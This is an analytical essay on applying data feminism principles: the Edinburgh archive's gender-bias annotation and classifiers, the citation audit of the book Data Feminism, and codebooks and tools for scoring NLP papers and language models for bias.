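*Uncertainty and Inclusivity in Gender Bias Annotation* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2022) turns the definition into eleven labels in three categories. Person Name labels record the gender that a description gives a named person. Linguistic labels mark gendered words, and annotators need knowledge of society to apply Contextual labels. The team renamed the labels "Woman" and "Man" to "Feminine" and "Masculine" because a pronoun doesn't establish how someone defines their own gender. When a description contains no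 pronoun, title or role that indicates gender, annotators choose "Unknown" instead of guessing from the name.

The team measured agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. One annotator's labels serve as the answer key. The score combines precision, the share of the other annotator's labels that match the key, and recall, the share of the key that the other annotator found. The table shows the range of scores across three pairs of annotators.

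| Label | What annotators marked | Agreement (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine, Masculine, Unknown | A person's name, by the gendered words around it | 0.43 to 0.85 |
| Non-binary | The same, for non-binary pronouns or titles | Never used |
| Gendered Pronoun | "He", "she" and similar words | 0.93 to 0.98 |
| Gendered Role | Words such as "son" or "Lady" | 0.72 to 0.87 |
| Generalization | A gendered word for a mixed group, such as "workmen" | 0.07 to 0.56 |
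| Occupation | A paid job | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Omission | Someone left out, or defined only through another person | 0.40 to 0.48 |
| Stereotype | A narrow expectation of how someone behaves | 0.24 to 0.57 |
| Empowering | A reclaimed insult, such as "queer" | One annotator, 80 times, with another meaning |

Annotators agreed most on grammar and least on bias. The agreement scores for Omission, Stereotype and Generalization would be poor in most annotation projects, and Havens and colleagues attribute the low scores to the subjectivity of gender bias.

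Differences in perspective explain only part of the annotators' disagreement. In the files that two of the annotators both labelled for Omission, one marked 4,635 cases and the other 2,290, and they agreed on 1,376. This gives a precision of 60%, a recall of 30% and an F1 score of 0.40. According to her notes, the annotator who marked fewer cases did not count an incomplete name as an omission if the full name appeared elsewhere in the collection, while the others counted it unless the full name was in the same description. Because of this difference, the two might have had identical views about women in history and still disagreed about hundreds of names. Similarly, annotators confused Generalization with Gendered Role until the team rewrote the definition, which it did only while merging their work.

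### Training classifiers and recording their limits

In the third activity, a team applies NLP methods and documents the known biases of its algorithms, the training process and the instructions to annotators. The Edinburgh researchers chose fairly simple models for this reason. *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pre-trained language model brings biases from its original training text, and that nobody has a reliable way to separate these from biases in the catalogue. The researchers' classifier for Omission and Stereotype represents each description by its words, giving more weight to rare ones, and learns which words tend to go with each label.

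The team merged the five annotators' work into 55,260 labels and trained a classifier on 11,888 descriptions. It divided the descriptions into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until it had tested on every part. It also tried giving the classifier the gendered words that two other models had found.

| Comparison | Omission (F1) | Stereotype (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 0.43 | 0.43 |
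| One annotator with the merged labels | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Basic classifier with the merged labels | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Best classifier with the merged labels | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Havens and colleagues report that the classifiers' scores exceed the agreement between annotators, but the two measures are not directly comparable. For Omission and Stereotype, the merged set keeps almost everything that any annotator marked, so the classifier learned from the annotators' combined judgment, whereas each annotator worked alone. The classifier also had an easier task, since it only had to decide whether a label applied somewhere in a description, while two annotators counted as agreeing only if they marked overlapping words.

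There is also no good evidence that gendered words help the classifier, since they raised its scores by only 0.01 to 0.02. In the 2025 paper, people's names and occupations helped most with Omission, and pronouns and roles helped most with Stereotype. Havens, Hosker and colleagues (2023) had reported the reverse in *Collaboration Across the Archival and Computational Sciences*. The scores for the two sets of words differ by less than 0.01 on either label in the 2025 paper, so the order may be chance.

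The scores are easier to judge as a cataloguer's workload. The best classifier for Omission has a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 57.1%. If each of the 4,032 Omission labels in the training data belongs to a different description, the classifier would flag about 2,725 of the 11,888 descriptions, and about 2,300 of those would contain an omission. A cataloguer who read the same number of descriptions at random would find about 920 with omissions. The classifier makes the search two and a half times as productive, but it misses about 1,730 descriptions with omissions. The feminicide alerts had the opposite balance, with high recall and more false alarms. That balance would also suit the archive better, because a person checks every flag and can dismiss a false one.

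The documentation is thorough in many ways, and the 2022 paper prints its full instructions and reports annotators' pay, backgrounds and hours. But the figures for the catalogue contain errors. In the 2020 paper, the word counts for the three types of description add up to 1,021,099, not 966,763. It gives the average length of a collection as 1,036 words in one place and 1,306 in another, but dividing the total by the number of collections gives 785. The 2022 paper puts the labelled text at 399,957 words, but its data statement gives 255,943. These errors don't undermine the findings about bias, but they show that even a team committed to documentation needs someone else to check it.

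### What archive staff made of it

In 2025 Havens and colleagues reported on a two-hour workshop with ten archivists, librarians and curators from the university. The participants first discussed three labelled descriptions, then looked at tables of the collections in which the classifiers had found the most bias.

Participants worried at first that the labels marked words for deletion. Old records often identify a woman only by a title and surname, and one participant pointed out that "if you lose 'Mrs.' then you lose all of their identity". Another had used a "Mrs." to identify a woman in a portrait, and discovered that her money had helped to build the couple's art collection. A title that an annotator marks as an omission can therefore be the best clue for filling in the missing information.

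Participants also found bias in the labels. One asked why "housekeeping" was not labeled an Occupation. The instructions restricted that label to paid jobs, so a dataset designed to expose the neglect of women's work left out much of that work. The rule for names classed Elizabeth II as Unknown because the description had no gendered word for her, and a participant objected that this hid a woman in power. The team's caution about guessing gender is sensible for little-known people, but in this case it discarded well-known information.

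The hardest disagreement was over who should decide which terms to use. The archive held records by a person who used the name "Highland traveler", which people now consider derogatory. A present-day member of the community had asked the archive to change the description to "Gypsy Roma Traveler". Under the methodology, researchers should weigh the insights of all stakeholder groups equally, but that does not settle a choice between two members of the same community, one of whom is dead. Participants agreed that the best approach was to include as many terms as possible and explain them, even though this would make the descriptions clumsy.

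Most participants saw the classifiers as a way to choose which descriptions a person should review. Some thought the results could help them train volunteers, examine their own wording or justify requests for more staff. They did not want full automation, and none commented on the charts of correct and incorrect predictions. They disagreed about why one collection had a high count. One participant suspected a fault in the data, while another was not surprised, because collectors had gathered its images at the height of the British Empire. Neither could be sure without reading the flagged descriptions.

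The workshop is useful evidence of what archivists want from such a tool, but it is not evidence that the tool works. The participants came from the partner institution, and nobody timed their work or counted the descriptions they improved. A better test would be to give cataloguers the classifier's suggestions for a random half of the collections and compare how many biased descriptions they corrected per hour in each half.

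Participants also found the discussion uncomfortable, calling it "intimidating" and "self-revealing", although the researchers repeatedly told them that they were not to blame for the catalogue. Citing the principle of elevating emotion and embodiment, Havens and colleagues ask future researchers to reduce such discomfort. People who feel accused may also keep their doubts to themselves, which would make their feedback more favourable than their actual views.

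### What goal is left if bias cannot be eliminated?

The 2020 paper argues that eliminating bias is impossible because all language comes from a particular time, place and worldview, yet it advises researchers to put "eliminating bias at the center of their research". An unreachable goal can still be useful, as hospitals try to prevent every infection without expecting to succeed. But the contradiction also arises because the paper uses "bias" in two senses.

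The paper defines biased language as language that harms people by reinforcing unequal power, but when it argues that bias is impossible to avoid, it uses "bias" to mean having any viewpoint at all. Every description has a viewpoint, but an archivist can still find the name of a woman whom the catalogue calls only a painter's mistress. The team could therefore have asked researchers to reduce the harms they can identify and disclose the viewpoint that remains.

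Havens's later work no longer aims to eliminate bias. *Towards Gender Biased Language Classification* (Havens, 2022) calls bias inevitable and sets out to make it transparent. Havens's doctoral thesis, *Recalibrating machine learning for social biases* (2024), recommends a shift from removing social biases towards acknowledging them. The 2025 paper discusses managing bias and argues that removing it from an archive can erase evidence of past injustice.

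The argument for documenting bias instead of removing it is strong for archives, because a historian needs to know that a cataloguer once used an offensive term. It is much weaker for a system that makes decisions about living people. A defendant whom a risk score wrongly rates as dangerous gains little from a note that the score is biased. Havens and colleagues accept that removing bias suits some uses. A team could choose between the two approaches by asking whether people will read the text as evidence about the past or a system will use it to treat someone differently today.

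The team also needs to measure whether transparency is working, because it could label every problem without fixing any. The archive could count how many flagged descriptions someone has reviewed, how many now include a name that was missing, and how many carry a date and a note about old terms. Participants wanted a catalogue that kept earlier versions of each description, which would let staff correct the wording without destroying evidence of what it used to say.

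### What it costs and whether it scales

Labelling took about 400 hours. Four doctoral students with experience in gender studies or archives worked 72 hours each at £18.52 an hour, nearly twice the minimum wage, for a total of £5,333.76. A fifth annotator, who led the work, spent 86 hours on it as part of a PhD. With at least two people reading each description, the work took about one hour per 1,000 words and cost about 1.3 pence a word. Labelling all 966,763 words at the same rate would take roughly 970 hours and cost roughly £12,900, which a university could afford.

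The other activities are harder to cost. The papers give no costs for the meetings, the background reading or the research into old cataloguing standards, and the project went from a methodology in 2020 to a published workshop in 2025. A classifier can show an archivist where information is missing, but someone still has to find it, and archivists have even less time than the researchers. One participant described having six months to catalogue a collection when finding out one woman's role would take a three-year PhD.

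Labelling by hand can't keep up with the collections now used to train language models. At the Edinburgh rate, labelling a trillion words would take about a billion hours and cost £13 billion. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) describes a way to extract billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from historical newspapers. Its warning about harmful language is a general notice that the catalogue information may contain outdated or biased terms and may leave out important perspectives. Such a notice costs almost nothing and covers every record, but it can't show users where any particular problem is.

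Reusing the labels and classifiers elsewhere is a possible middle course. Research Libraries UK reports that Havens is extending the work with the special collections team at Newcastle University, with a grant from the National Archives. According to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Finding her name in the archive*, Newcastle will use the models to check its own catalogues for gender bias in how they name and describe the holdings. This is a harder test than the one in Edinburgh, where the classifier may have benefited from similar wording in descriptions of the same collection. To measure how well the models work, Newcastle's archivists would need to label a sample of their own descriptions and compare the results. Without that comparison, they could not tell whether the models were detecting bias or only wording similar to Edinburgh's.

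Havens and colleagues hoped that researchers would collect case studies and look for patterns across them. This requires some common labels, but the labels that annotators apply most consistently, such as Gendered Pronoun, reveal the least about bias. Omission is more useful, but how annotators applied it depended on whether they looked for a name in one description or in the whole collection. Case studies can share a label only if they also share rules for applying it, so publishing full instructions, as the Edinburgh team did, matters more than publishing scores.

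### Evaluating a large language model

The methodology is easier to apply to a particular use of a large language model than to the model itself. For example, an archive might want to know whether a chatbot can draft its descriptions. The question is practical, since Havens's *Publications* lists a 2026 evaluation of AI-generated records for community archives.

To examine power, the archive would list the five groups again. The producers now include the people who wrote the model's training text, whom the archive cannot identify, and the company's annotators, whom it probably cannot reach. A data biography of the model would be mostly blank, but the archive can write a full one for the items it uses in the test. It can more easily consult the other groups, including the staff who would edit the drafts, visitors who search the catalogue, and living members of the communities whose records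 it holds. These groups could also decide that the archive should not use a chatbot for some collections, since under the methodology the best decision may be not to build a system.

Next, the team would define the bias, perhaps as the model's failure to name a woman whom the document names. It would also have to look for invented names, because a language model can make up a plausible first name for a woman recorded only as "Mrs. Cane". A test that counted only omissions would reward such inventions, which are worse for a historian than missing names. Archivists would therefore have to check every name against the document.

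To test the model, the team could choose 500 items at random from those that mention a woman. Annotators would label the model's draft and the archivist's description of each item without being told which was which. Edinburgh's labelled descriptions average 34 words, so 1,000 texts of that length would take about 34 hours and £450 at the Edinburgh rate, plus the time needed to check the documents. If the model left out a named woman in 10% of its drafts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 13%. The team would need to compare that rate with the archivists' own, because a model that omits 10% may still improve on a catalogue that omits 20%.

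The concern that led the Edinburgh team to avoid pre-trained models is less serious here, because the archive can reject a draft with a biased phrase without knowing whether the phrase came from the model's training text or an old catalogue entry. To fix the problem, the archive would need to know the source, which it could find by running the test again without showing the model any existing entries.

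An archive could also have a language model label its whole catalogue instead of annotators, for very little money. It would still need human labels to check the model, because a model can apply the same definition as local annotators and reach different answers, as happened with the Arabic sexism dataset. The Edinburgh labels could serve as a first check if the team reported the model's agreement with each annotator separately, since the model could score high against the merged set while agreeing closely with one person and little with another.

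The result would hold only for one version of the model, one set of instructions to it and one archive. The archive would have to repeat the test whenever the company updates the model. The test takes 34 hours, which is manageable once but harder every few months. The archive could reuse a fixed set of items and keep them unpublished so that they do not end up in the next model's training data. Withholding the items conflicts with the methodology's emphasis on open documentation, but the archive can still publish the labels, the instructions to annotators and the results.

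## Scoring research papers against the principles

D'Ignazio and Klein tested *Data Feminism* against numerical targets before publishing it. Jenn Roberts, an equity consultant, had proposed similar metrics for an earlier project, a hackathon to improve breast pumps. For the book, they set targets that matched forms of oppression such as racism and colonialism. Isabel Carter, a journalism graduate, then catalogued the people, projects and organizations the book mentions. They calculated the results twice, for the draft they posted online and for the copyedited manuscript. The table shows eight of the targets.

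| Target | Draft | Final manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of cited feminist scholarship by people of color | 36% | 32% |
| 75% of feminist data projects led by people of color | 49% | 42% |
| 75% of all citations and examples from women and nonbinary people | 67% | 62% |
| 30% of projects from the Global South | 8.5% | 7% |
| 50% of feminist projects from outside universities | 88% | 78% |
| 50% of feminist projects quoting people directly affected | 49% | 34% |
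| A transgender example or theorist in every chapter | 3 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
| An Indigenous example or theorist in every chapter | 5 of 10 | 7 of 9 |

All six percentages fell during revision, and only the share of projects from outside universities stayed above its target. The figures for the two chapter targets rose. These targets were easier to reach because nine well-chosen examples are enough for one per chapter, while a percentage falls whenever other references are added. Another target was to include a nonvisual way of presenting data in every chapter, but its final figure in the published table is "TK", a publisher's placeholder for information to come.

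Between the two counts, references to scholarship and projects led by people of color rose from 92 to 243, but references to those led by white people rose from 136 to 475. The share led by people of color, out of the two groups combined, therefore fell from 40% to 34%. Another 78 references to work led by people of color would have kept it at 40%. Reaching 75% without removing any references would have taken 1,425, almost six times as many as the book has.

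D'Ignazio and Klein give two explanations. They did not recalculate the shares while revising because they feared choosing people for their identity and "gaming the system". They also answered reviewers' requests for more citations by naming scholars they already knew, which reproduced academia's biases. In an interview for HASTAC's *2024 Collaborative Book Review* (2024), D'Ignazio added that many reviewers had recommended authors the two had deliberately left out because they were already part of the canon. She joked that the philosopher Michel Foucault came up at least 50 times.

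Klein thought that the main text would have scored better than the notes, because she and D'Ignazio had carefully chosen whom to put at the centre of each story. They included the notes so that nobody would accuse them of manipulating the numbers. Publishing both figures would have avoided the problem. Suppose a book discusses ten people at length and names 90 others in passing. If eight of the ten and 20 of the 90 are people of color, the overall share is 28%, but the share among the ten whom readers will remember is 80%. Carter had recorded whether each reference was passing or central, so the book could have included this comparison.

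The 30% target for the Global South never fit the book's scope well. Klein told the interviewers that she and D'Ignazio had decided to centre the book on the United States because they were not the right people to speak for data practices everywhere. Missing this target is therefore weaker evidence about their habits than missing the one for scholars of color.

D'Ignazio said that they would not have known how far they had fallen short without counting, but she disliked "putting people into these buckets" and did not know whether she would do it again.

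### Deciding who counts as what

Carter's count required a lot of judgment. Each person and project the book named counted as one reference. Companies counted only if they played an active part in an example and appeared more than once, so the audit includes Target but not Instagram. The audit lists General Motors as "white" and "man" because the book discusses the company's discrimination against Black women. An organization with an all-white board counted as white.

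Carter looked up people's race, gender and country of origin online, and warned that these classifications were questionable because nobody had asked the people themselves. Some trans and nonbinary people keep their identity private, so an auditor who relies on public information will undercount them. The audit therefore ran into the paradox of exposure, since asking each person would be more accurate but could pressure people to disclose something that endangers them.

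Readers can score a research paper by judging what it reports about its data, without classifying its authors. This avoids the most uncomfortable part of Carter's work, but a paper can describe good conduct that never took place or leave out good conduct that did.

### Scoring papers in English and Arabic

*Applying Data Feminism Principles to Assess Bias in English and Arabic NLP Research* (Mayeda, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a codebook, a set of written rules that lets several readers score texts in the same way, for evaluating how papers position their datasets in relation to the principles. The researchers used five-point scales to score a random sample of papers on many NLP topics in the two languages. Most papers did not sufficiently address social bias and averaged close to 1, but a small group that made ethical interventions scored very high.

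The design's best feature is its random sample of papers from many topics. Most reviews of bias research start with papers about bias, so they describe specialists. The random sample also includes papers by people who may never have considered bias, so it is a better guide to the field as a whole.

The abstract gives the result but not the number of papers, the agreement between scorers or separate averages for Arabic and English, all of which matter for comparing the two languages. Reporting on annotators' pay has improved a great deal since 2018, so if one language's sample contained older papers, it would probably score worse for that reason alone. A fair comparison would match papers by year and topic.

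An average near 1 can also come from very different distributions of scores. If 95 of 100 papers score 1 and five score 5, the average is 1.2, the same as if 80 score 1 and 20 score 2. The first case is more hopeful, because a few teams do excellent work that everyone else could copy, while in the second nobody does much. The abstract describes something closer to the first case, so its finding is more hopeful than the average suggests.

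### One invented paper, two readers

A hypothetical paper introduces 12,000 reader comments from Jordanian news sites, labelled abusive or not abusive. The scoring scale in this example is also invented and is not the one in the study's codebook. A paper scores 1 on a principle if it does not address it, 2 if it mentions it without detail, 3 if it gives details specific to its dataset, 4 if it explains how those details affect the data, and 5 if the team changed the project because of them.

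| Principle | What the paper says | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine power | Women journalists receive most of the abuse | 3 | 2 |
| Challenge power | An association of women journalists will get the filter free | 3 | 1 |
| Elevate emotion and embodiment | Annotators could take breaks from upsetting comments | 3 | 1 |
| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | A footnote regrets that the data record only men and women | 2 | 2 |
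| Embrace pluralism | The team publishes every annotator's label, not only the majority's | 4 | 3 |
| Consider context | The paper lists the sites, the dates and the dialect | 3 | 3 |
| Make labor visible | It names the annotators and gives their total pay, but not their hours | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The readers agree on three of the seven principles, and their averages differ by almost a point. Both have good reasons for their scores. Reader A gives the breaks a 3 because the team took the annotators' feelings seriously. Reader B gives them a 1 because the principle treats feeling as a source of knowledge, and the team learned nothing from what upset the annotators. They differ over the free filter because Reader B thinks giving it away after the research is finished doesn't affect how the paper presents its data.

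A codebook can settle such disputes with a rule, for example that breaks count only under labor, as working conditions. Reader A's score for emotion would then fall to 1 and the average to 2.7, though the paper is unchanged. Each added rule makes readers more consistent but also commits them to a contested reading of a principle. Some principles may not apply to every paper. A team that builds a parser for tax law has little to say about embodiment, and its paper's average will depend on whether the rule is to score embodiment as 1 or to skip it.

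When nearly every paper scores 1, the usual measure of agreement is misleading. Suppose two readers sort 100 papers into those that score 1 and those that score higher. Both give 88 papers a 1, and both score two papers higher. They disagree on the other ten, with each reader scoring five of them higher. They agree on 90% of the papers, but each reader gives a 1 to 93 papers, so readers who scored at random with those proportions would agree about 87% of the time (0.93² + 0.07²). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Birhane and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they counted the values in machine learning papers.

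In this example, both readers found that most papers score 1, so that finding would hold. But they agreed on only two of the 12 papers that either of them scored above 1, so the list of excellent papers would be unreliable. Anyone who wants to present the best papers as models therefore needs to test agreement on the high-scoring papers separately.

### The bias report generator

Papers can score low for reasons other than disagreement with the principles. LaTeX Ninja's *Why the Digital Humanities Haven’t Embraced Data Feminism* (2026), a blog post about humanities scholars who use computers, describes an "implementation gap". The principles are clear and memorable but broad, and many people lack the time to turn them into research practice. Some also assume that data feminism is not meant for them.

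Mayeda and colleagues used what they learned from scoring to build a prototype web form, Computing for Social Good's *Data Feminism Bias Report Generator*, that produces a standardized bias report for a dataset. Authors pick one source, such as Reddit or Wikipedia, and fill in a separate form for each additional source. They then choose one of the 20 most widely spoken languages, a dialect and its countries, how formal the language is, and the genre or platform. The form also separates the dates when people wrote the text from the dates when the researchers collected it.

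As the author answers, the software looks for matching entries in its database and shows them as suggested biases. The page's example is that men make up 81% of Wikipedia's editors. If the database has no match, the author gets an empty text box, and can also add new categories. Most of the database still has little in it. The fullest entries are for Reddit and Wikipedia among the sources, and for Arabic and Chinese among the languages. Anyone can propose a study or statistic to add, and the team has published the code.

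The suggestions are the main advance over datasheets and data statements, which mostly leave authors to research their own answers. Authors using Wikipedia data, for example, will learn from the form who writes Wikipedia. But the report may then describe the source instead of the dataset. A collection of Arabic Wikipedia articles about football may have a very different mix of contributors from Wikipedia as a whole. Even the overall figure is uncertain, since other surveys have found a higher share of men. Each suggestion should therefore come with the date and method of the study behind it, and authors should say whether they checked it against their own data.

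The questions also mostly concern the text and its origins. A team that wants to report what it paid its annotators, or whether the writers consented, may have to add those categories itself. Teams with the worst pay or consent practices are the least likely to add them.

### Other reviews of bias research

Papers about bias have serious gaps too. In 2020 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in NLP systems and found that their motivations were often vague and inconsistent. Many did not explain why the behaviour they called bias was harmful. Some used "racial bias" to mean prejudice expressed in a text, and others used it to mean prejudice against the person who wrote the text. The difference matters because a filter could catch racist comments reliably and still flag harmless comments by Black users.

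Stańczak and Augenstein describe research on gender bias as split into communities that often ignore one another's work. Papers tend to measure one narrow kind of bias, often without a baseline, and most study English or a few other well-resourced languages. The Arabic half of Mayeda and colleagues' sample is therefore useful whatever its scores, because reviews limited to English can't show how researchers elsewhere handle the subject.

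Blodgett also worked on a later review, by Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), of a different set of 146 papers, all proposing ways to measure bias. The reviewers asked whether the measures were "actionable", meaning whether someone who had the results would know enough to act on them. Much of the information needed for this was missing from the papers.

These reviews all show that researchers often leave out what readers need to know about bias, but they can't confirm Mayeda and colleagues' average because each one judges different papers by a different standard. For example, a paper could define bias precisely, as Blodgett's team would want, and still score 1 on labor because it never mentions its annotators. Another could describe its annotators in detail but, like about half of the papers in Devinney and colleagues' review, never explain what it means by gender.

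The information readers need from the principle scores depends on what they will do with it. An author whose paper scores 1.3 needs to know which principles lowered the score and what would raise it. A conference might need to know only how many papers fall below some minimum. A researcher choosing a dataset needs to know whether its weaknesses affect the intended use, which an average across seven principles cannot show.

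### Testing language models against the principles

Two members of Mayeda and colleagues' team, Laila Shereen Sakr and Mai ElSherief, are extending the idea from papers to large language models. With three colleagues in the Network of Arab Women in AI, they are studying how these models do or don't embody the principles of data feminism, and what a feminist language dataset would be. A+ Alliance's *The Network of Arab Women in AI (NAWAI) is pioneering Feminist Data* describes their plans to identify biases in generative AI, create datasets together and lay the groundwork for software suited to the Middle East and North Africa, but gives no results. The American University in Cairo reports that its regional hub for feminist AI has supported related work on Arabic feminist datasets.

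The principles describe what people do, so some of them are hard to apply to a model. A model did not hire its annotators and can't raise their pay. If a tester asks a chatbot who labelled its training data, it may invent a fluent answer, so the company is the right place to ask. It is also hard to test whether a model "challenges power", because the result depends on whose instructions the model follows and what its owner allows.

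Pluralism and context are easier to test. Researchers could give a model only two colleges' official assault counts and ask which college is safer. A model that considers context should reply that the answer depends on reporting rates, as with the Clery Act figures. The question should not mention feminism or reporting rates, because a model trained on discussions of the book could repeat the sixth principle and still fail to apply it.

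Asking the same questions in English and Arabic would show whether the model reasons equally well in both. Suppose it passes 70 of 100 questions in English and 55 in Arabic. If the two sets of questions are independent, the 95% interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 2 to 28 points, so the test would show that a gap probably exists but give only a rough idea of its size. Translating the same questions makes the comparison more precise, as long as the translation doesn't make them harder.

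A good result would still be weak evidence of how the company made the model. A system could answer every question about context perfectly even if its developer had trained it on text taken without consent and labelled by badly paid workers. A company that advertised the result as proof of feminist AI would be ignoring that process.

### What the scores measure

A paper's score measures what its authors wrote, which often understates or overstates what they did. A team may pay its annotators well but leave out the rate because of the conference's page limit. Another may copy a paragraph on bias from its last paper without examining bias in the new work.

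Some researchers may also have reasons not to mention feminism. D'Ignazio told HASTAC that norms in some fields prevent people from being openly feminist, and that feminism "has to be undercover sometimes". A project that hides its feminism could be excellent and still score 1. If the pressure to hide it is stronger in one country than in another, a comparison between languages would partly measure how safe researchers feel.

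Scoring published papers leaves out teams that abandon a dataset, because they usually have no paper to publish. Under the second principle, abandoning a dataset may be the right decision, so the sample excludes some of the people who took the principle most seriously.

Describing one's own position is easier to score than acting on it. ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2025 includes, besides Mayeda and colleagues' study, *Disclosure without Engagement*, a review by Hope Schroeder, Akshansh Pareek and Solon Barocas of "positionality statements", in which authors describe their own background. A codebook might give credit for the kind of disclosure named in that title. A sentence giving the authors' gender and nationality is easy to add, and it would raise a paper's score on some scales even if it had no effect on the research.

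If a conference or funder began to use the scores, authors would write to raise them. The bias report generator makes this more likely because it can produce in minutes much of the text that a reader looks for. Average scores could then rise from 1 to 3 without anyone having changed a dataset. D'Ignazio and Klein tried to avoid this kind of gaming by not watching their metrics, and their numbers got worse. They later wished they had planned one more pass through the manuscript to correct the proportions. A team using the codebook on its own project could do something similar by scoring it once while the annotators' instructions are still a draft and the team can act on a low score.

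A checklist describes data feminism poorly but may be useful as a minimum standard. Few people would object to requiring every dataset paper to state its annotators' hourly pay. But a paper's total score is a poor measure of justice, because the hardest decisions in the book, such as whose account to trust when members of a community disagree, have no correct answer to score.

### What would validate the scores

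The easiest check is to have people who did not write the codebook apply it. These readers should have different backgrounds, and some should work mainly in Arabic. Researchers should report agreement separately for each principle. They should also deliberately include many high-scoring papers, since a random sample contains too few to test whether readers recognize them.

Researchers should also check that the codebook measures something specific to data feminism. Klein told HASTAC that readers had asked why the book had that title when it was "just describing good research practices". If scores mostly rise with a paper's length, or with how carefully it documents details such as software versions and random seeds, the codebook is measuring thoroughness, which is useful but can be measured without the seven principles.

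A stronger test would compare the scores with what the teams did. Researchers could contact the teams behind 30 high-scoring and 30 low-scoring papers, ask for their annotation instructions and payment records, and interview some of the annotators without their employers present. If annotators for the high-scoring papers report better pay and more say in the labels, the scores are evidence of how teams acted. Teams with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse, so the study would have to report which teams refused.

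Showing that higher scores go with better data is harder. Researchers could train the same model on high-scoring and low-scoring datasets for one task, such as detecting abuse, and compare its errors on different groups of people, using test data that neither set of authors made. Funding would complicate the comparison, because a well-funded team can afford both good labels and a long ethics section. To address this, a conference could give the generator to a random half of the teams that are about to collect data, then have readers judge the papers and datasets without knowing which teams received it. If only the papers improved, the scores would be measuring how people write.
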